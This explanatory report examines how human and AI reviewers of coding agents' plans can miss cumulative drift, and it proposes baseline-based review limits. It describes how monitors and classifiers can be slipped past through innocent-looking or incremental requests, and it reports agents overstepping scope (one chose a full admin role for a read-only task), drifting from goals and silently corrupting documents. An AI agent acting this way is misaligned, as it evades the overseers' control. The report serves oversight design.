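The most detailed public documentation covers coding agents, in which a language model reads and edits files and runs commands on a computer. In Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, a user can start in "plan mode". According to Anthropic's *permission modes*, Claude then explores the files and writes a plan, but normally can't edit the code until the user approves it. The user can edit the plan, tell Claude to keep planning, or approve it. When approving the plan, the user can choose to check each edit or to use "auto mode", in which a separate classifier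 model allows or blocks actions. Auto mode is now the default for new interactive sessions.

OpenAI's Codex also has a plan mode. Codex works in a sandbox that limits which files it can change and whether it can reach the network. OpenAI says that under the "on-request" policy, Codex asks for approval only when it needs to go beyond the sandbox, and either the user or a reviewer agent can answer. In Google's Antigravity, agents produce task lists and implementation plans that users can comment on. Google says the agents incorporate the comments without stopping work.

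All three can show what changed in the files. They often use Git, a tool that records versions of code, to make the comparison. Each recorded version is called a commit, and a branch is a series of commits that starts from a shared version.

| Agent | What the user sees during the work | Other comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Each edit, if the user chose to check edits one by one | Changes since the last commit, through Git |
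| Codex | All changes not yet committed | Changes in the last turn, or on the whole branch |
| Antigravity 2.0 | All changes in the whole chat | None for the last turn, according to a user |

The Codex entries come from OpenAI's *Review*. The Antigravity entries come from a forum post, *Easy way to see "diff" of the last turn in Antigravity 2.0*, whose writer found the cumulative view unhelpful and wanted to see only the latest changes. Another coding agent, Qoder, offers separate views of the last turn, the current task and all uncommitted changes, according to its *review and commit*.

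All of these views compare files with earlier versions of those files, not with the approved plan, so they can show that a setting changed but not that the plan never mentioned it. The whole-branch view comes closest to a baseline comparison because it compares the files with how they were when the work started. A view of uncommitted changes resets after every commit. Agents can make commits themselves, and if the database agent committed its work after each amendment, the user would see only the latest amendment in that view.

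An agent may present a revised plan without showing what changed. In *Adjusting Codex plan mode*, a user complains that Codex rewrites the whole plan when asked for a small change, so the user has to reread it all to find the difference.

Office work is moving the same way. Anthropic said in an October update to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. An automated check will review actions that users would otherwise be asked to approve.

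### Whether the approved plan survives a summary

A language model can work with only a limited amount of text at once. When a long session approaches that limit, the agent replaces the conversation with a summary, a step called compaction. Duke University's *Managing Context in Coding Agent Conversations* warns that the summary may lose exact file names and code details.

After compaction, Claude Code re-reads the five most recently modified files that Claude has read or edited, at most, according to Anthropic's *context window*. It restores a long file only as a reference to its location. A plan that Claude saved on the first day and never changed could therefore be left out if five other files were modified more recently. *Inside Claude Code's Compaction System*, an outside analysis by Decode Claude, lists "plan state" among the things Claude Code restores, but only in workflows that require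 a plan. Whether the approved text survives seems to depend on how the session began.

According to the user who complained about rewriting, Codex keeps the proposed plan in the conversation. Another user reports in *Small tip* that approving a plan copies its full text into the next message. A newer option lets Codex start work in a fresh conversation (*Build the plan in a fresh context*). This puts the plan prominently at the start, but a later summary could still shorten it.

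Few teams seem to keep plans with their code. *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (2026) searched 36,710 software projects and found 85 plan files, all in just ten projects. The search covered three standard folders, so it would have missed plans saved elsewhere.

Limits that a user states in conversation can disappear too. If a user tells Claude not to deploy anything before a review, the classifier blocks deployment as long as that message remains in the conversation, but compaction may remove it. Anthropic advises users who need a guarantee to write a "deny rule", which Claude Code stores separately from the conversation.

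### How often approvers say yes

| Decision | Share refused |
|---|---|
| Claude Code users, on single permission requests | 3% |
| Claude Code users, on plans | 39% |
| Testers, on a dangerous command planted in a coding session | 13.6% |
| Auto mode, on the same commands | 89% |
| OpenAI's reviewer agent, on requests to leave the sandbox | About 1% |

The first four figures come from Anthropic. Most permission requests are probably safe, so a 97% approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. The planted commands are better evidence. Of 1,053 paid testers, 143 refused the command. Testers caught about 17% of the commands planted early in a session and about 5% of those planted after 50 or more requests, while auto mode's rate did not change with session length. However, Anthropic was arguing for its own automatic reviewer, and the testers were not working on their own projects.

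The 39% suggests that people pay more attention to a whole plan than to one command. Some of those refusals must be ordinary requests for improvements, and the figure doesn't show whether users refused the right plans. Still, it supports having people review the whole plan a few times and letting software check single actions.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's reviewer agent. In the paper's illustration of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stay inside the sandbox, where the reviewer does not review them. The reviewer approves 713 of the other 720. In tests, it refused 90.3% of invented cases of overeager behaviour, such as weakening security or making irreversible changes.

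These tests measure whether a reviewer catches an action that is dangerous by itself, not whether it would refuse the last of eight harmless-looking requests. Trębacz and colleagues point out that their reviewer judges an action when the agent asks to leave the sandbox, so an agent with hidden intentions could make a request that looks innocent.

### Goal drift in simulated trading

Approvers would have less need to watch the total change if agents reliably kept to their instructions. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested whether an AI agent would do so in a simulated investment fund. They told the agent either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. They then sent it news articles and emails that favoured the other goal, but never told it to change its goal.

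The goal drift score compares the share of the budget that the agent invested as instructed with the share it invested in a run without pressure. If the share is 80% without pressure and 60% with it, the score is 0.2. Because the baseline is the run without pressure, an agent that misunderstood its goal from the start would not count as drifting. After 30 steps, the four models scored between 0.51 and 0.93 when told to maximise profits, and between 0.25 and 0.37 when told to minimise emissions. A more forceful instruction reduced the drift considerably.

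In another test, the agent had to pursue profits for a while and then return to cutting emissions. Most models drifted further the longer the temporary phase lasted, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept almost perfectly to its goal even after 64 steps. Agents drifted more through inaction than through action, because they bought the right shares but failed to sell the wrong ones. Arike and colleagues suspect that agents copy the pattern of their earlier behaviour. When they replaced an agent's earlier replies with random text, the agent did worse as the amount of random text grew. Most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant.

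*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the pressure test with newer models and found almost no drift over 30 steps. When the newer models took over from GPT-4o mini, an older model that had already drifted, several continued in the wrong direction, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the stated goal. After a temporary phase of 32 steps, only GPT-5.1 did.

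Many of the models that failed this last test put new money into the right shares but did not sell the wrong ones they had inherited. Suppose an agent inherits $800 of unsuitable shares and buys $100 of suitable ones in each of the next two quarters. An approver who checks each purchase finds nothing wrong, yet 80% of the portfolio still serves the wrong goal. Menon and colleagues detect this because their score measures the whole portfolio against the goal in the agent's original instructions. An AI agent that takes over a heavily amended plan from another could make the same mistake.

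### Documents and code after many edits

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measured how much models damaged documents in 52 fields, from accounting to music notation. Each model received pairs of instructions in which the second should undo the first, such as splitting a ledger into separate files by category and then merging the files in date order. After ten such round trips, or 20 edits, the three strongest of 19 models had lost an average of 25% of the content. The average loss across all 19 was 50%.

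Short tests were a poor guide to performance over longer runs. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 both scored about 91% after two edits, but after 20 edits GPT-5 had fallen to 48% and Kimi to 64%. The strongest models mostly corrupted content instead of deleting it, so someone who checked only that every entry was still there could miss the damage.

About 80% of the damage came from occasional round trips that each lost at least ten percentage points. A step limit of ten points would therefore have flagged most of the damage, if the approver could measure it. Smaller losses still added up to about five of the 28.5 points that GPT-5.4 lost over 20 edits, by Laban and colleagues' breakdown.

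*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) had agents write a program and then extend it as new requirements arrived. At each of 196 stages across 36 problems, the agent saw the new requirements and its existing code but not the earlier conversation. The best model, GPT-5.5, met the new requirements at 28.1% of stages, but did so without breaking any earlier requirement at only 14.8%. So nearly half of the stages that passed when judged on the new requirements alone failed when judged on all the requirements so far.

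Orlanski and colleagues also measured "structural erosion", the share of a program's complexity in its most complicated functions. Erosion rose in 77% of runs. Over the same stages, the share of lines that agents changed fell from 97.4% to 29.5%. Some of that fall would occur in any growing program, but a reviewer would still have seen smaller changes relative to the program as the code got worse. Instructions to write cleaner code improved the first version but did not slow the later decline.

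| Study | Comparison with the starting point | Comparison with the previous version |
|---|---|---|
| Arike and colleagues | Investments, against a run without pressure | None |
| Menon and colleagues | The whole portfolio, against the goal in the original instructions | None |
| Laban and colleagues | Likeness to the original document | Drop in that likeness during one round trip |
| Orlanski and colleagues | Whether the code meets every requirement so far | Share of lines changed at each stage |

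Newer models have replaced all of those tested here, so the loss figures will soon be out of date. In Laban and colleagues' test, OpenAI's models went from keeping 14.7% of a document to keeping 71.5% in 16 months. The case for measuring against the original document will still apply, because early scores and individual steps were poor guides to the total loss at every level of ability.

### Testing the reviewers

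No published study appears to have shown AI reviewers the same series of amendments and varied only whether they could see the original plan. *Boiling the Frog* (2026) is related, but it tests the agent doing the work rather than a reviewer. It gives the agent a series of increasingly risky requests in a workspace that persists between them, and counts a failure when the agent puts a file into a state defined in advance as unsafe.

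*Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026) tested how well AI models could find statements that were no longer true in a software project's rules for coding agents. A single audit by Claude Sonnet 5.5, the best of three models, found an average of 49.6% of 47 real errors. Nine audits together found 30 of the 37 errors that contradicted another current file, but only two of the five that were visible solely in the project's history. Five cases are too few to establish a rate, but they suggest that storing earlier versions is not enough and that someone should show the reviewer the original.

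The auditors found 65% to 83% of the errors the researcher had planted, a much higher share than they found of real errors. The planted commands in Anthropic's study and the invented cases in OpenAI's may also be easier to catch than the mistakes agents make in real work.

### The database example under four rules

The database agent asks to raise the cost eight times, each time by 9% over the last approved cost. Suppose a request over the limit goes to a senior manager, who reviews the whole plan and approves the request each time.

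| Rule | Requests that need a full review | Number of full reviews | One rise from $10,000 to $12,500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% step limit | None | 0 | Reviewed |
| 30% limit from the original | Fourth to eighth | 5 | Passes |
| Both limits together | Fourth to eighth | 5 | Reviewed |
| 30% limit from the last full review | Fourth and eighth | 2 | Passes |

The step limit takes little of the manager's time but never catches the doubling in cost. Under the limit measured from the original, the manager has to review the fourth request, which brings the cost to $14,116, 41% above the original $10,000. The manager also has to review every later request, because the cost stays more than 30% above the original. If a full review takes an hour and a quick check two minutes, the eight requests take 16 minutes under the step limit and just over five hours under the limit measured from the original.

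Using both limits adds protection against a sudden jump. A 25% rise in one step is within the 30% limit against the original but well over the step limit. US defence law similarly tests weapons costs against two baselines. Laban and colleagues' results support using both limits for AI work, since most of the damage came from large single losses and the rest built up slowly.

Under the last rule, each full review sets a new reference. After the manager approves $14,116, the next full review comes when the cost passes about $18,350. The seventh request, at $18,280, is just below that, and the eighth exceeds it. The two full reviews and six quick checks take a little over two hours. Adding a 10% step limit would not increase the total time in this series and would also catch the jump to $12,500.

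The difference in the number of full reviews is greater when an agent makes many small requests. If it asked for 70 successive rises of 1%, a 30% limit measured from the original would require 44 full reviews, while the same limit measured from the last review would require two, at the 27th and 54th requests. Lowering the limit doesn't always add full reviews. With a 20% limit measured from the last review, the original eight requests still need two, but earlier, at the third and sixth.

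The rule that takes less work has the same weakness as any rebaselining, because a manager who compares each plan only with the last one reviewed could approve a long series of 41% rises. The rule is safe only if the manager also sees the original plan during the full review.

### What to compare besides cost and text

Suppose one line of the database plan says "give the agent the viewer role on the cloud account", and an amendment changes "viewer" to "owner". The cost stays the same and only one word changes. Fox and colleagues' measure gives this amendment the same distance as swapping one backup tool for another, even though the agent could now delete any system in the account.

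Anthropic describes a similar internal incident in which someone asked Claude to set up read-only billing access and Claude chose a role with full administrative control. The classifier blocked the role because it went far beyond the request. Conversely, Codex sometimes rewrites every sentence of a plan without changing the work.

Laban and colleagues had to solve this problem to score their documents, so they broke each document into its parts and compared those. In a recipe, changing 200 grams of butter to 800 lowers the score sharply, while writing 0.2 kilograms instead of 200 grams does not change it. General measures of similarity, including the judgement of another AI model, accounted for at most 25% of the variation in their scores.

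An approver could treat a plan the same way and compare its parts. Suppose the database agent's later amendments also change what it may do. A form for the eighth request might look like this:

| | First approved | Last full review | Now | After this amendment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | $10,000 | $14,116 | $18,280 | $19,926 |
| Purpose | Move the customer database | Move the customer database | Move the customer database | Move it and combine it with sales records |
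| Systems touched | Two | Two | Three | Three |
| Access rights | Read and copy customer records | Read and copy customer records | Also send files to an outside supplier | Also delete customer records |
| Can the company undo it? | Yes | Yes | Yes, but not files already sent | No, because the old copy is gone |

The purpose row of this proposed form should use the words of the person who asked for the work, since an agent's own summary may have drifted along with the plan. Claude Code's classifier similarly reads the user's messages and blocks actions that go beyond what they ask for.

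A reviewer needs to compare whole sets of access rights, because two permissions that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. Reading customer records is necessary for the move, and sending files to a supplier may be reasonable, but an agent that can do both can leak the records. A reviewer who sees only the newly requested permission has no reason to object. A percentage limit wouldn't help either, because the danger comes from the combination.

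The list of systems touched should include any that other teams rely on, even if the agent changes only one setting there. The approver should judge reversibility by what it would take to undo all the amendments, not just the latest. Some of Claude Code's default rules already use the start of a session as their baseline. The classifier blocks the irreversible destruction of files that existed before the session began. It also doesn't trust outside code repositories connected during the session, so an agent can't widen its own trusted area one connection at a time.

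### Who may reset the baseline

Claude Code lets a user return to plan mode and approve a new plan at any time, but none of the documentation cited here covers how to compare the new plan with the old one. The approaches below are proposals.

The agent doing the work should never be able to replace the baseline, because it would then control how its own growth is measured, as the US Defense Department did before 2006. Only a person with authority over the original terms, or someone that person has named, should replace it. An AI reviewer could approve or refuse amendments within the limits. Two full reviews in eight requests is a modest demand on a person, though a full review of every amendment would be impractical.

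Before deciding, that person should see:

1. The first approved plan, the plan at the last full review and the proposed plan, side by side.
2. Every amendment since the start, with its reasons, and every request that someone refused.
3. How much of the change came from outside causes such as higher prices, with evidence from someone other than the agent.
4. The cost of finishing, of stopping now and of returning to an earlier version.

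The approver should be able to approve an amendment without resetting the baseline. A manager might accept an extra $1,000 to meet a deadline and still want the next request measured against the old figure. After a reset, the earlier baselines should stay on file and appear at the next full review.

The agent should not be able to change the file that holds the approved plan. In auto mode, Claude can edit most files in its working folder without review, so a plan stored there is not secure. Anthropic already protects Claude's session transcripts in this way. By default, the classifier blocks Claude from writing to them but lets it read them.

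An AI reviewer also needs a fixed standard. Its developer may update the model, and the new version may accept requests that the old one refused. *Who Drifted* (2026) proposes a way to detect this in systems where one AI model, the judge, scores another. A fixed set of examples that people have already labelled is mixed in with the judge's other work, and the judge rescores them from time to time. The examples never change, so a change in their scores must come from the judge. A company could do the same with old amendments that its managers have already ruled on, including some that were acceptable alone but took the plan too far from the original.
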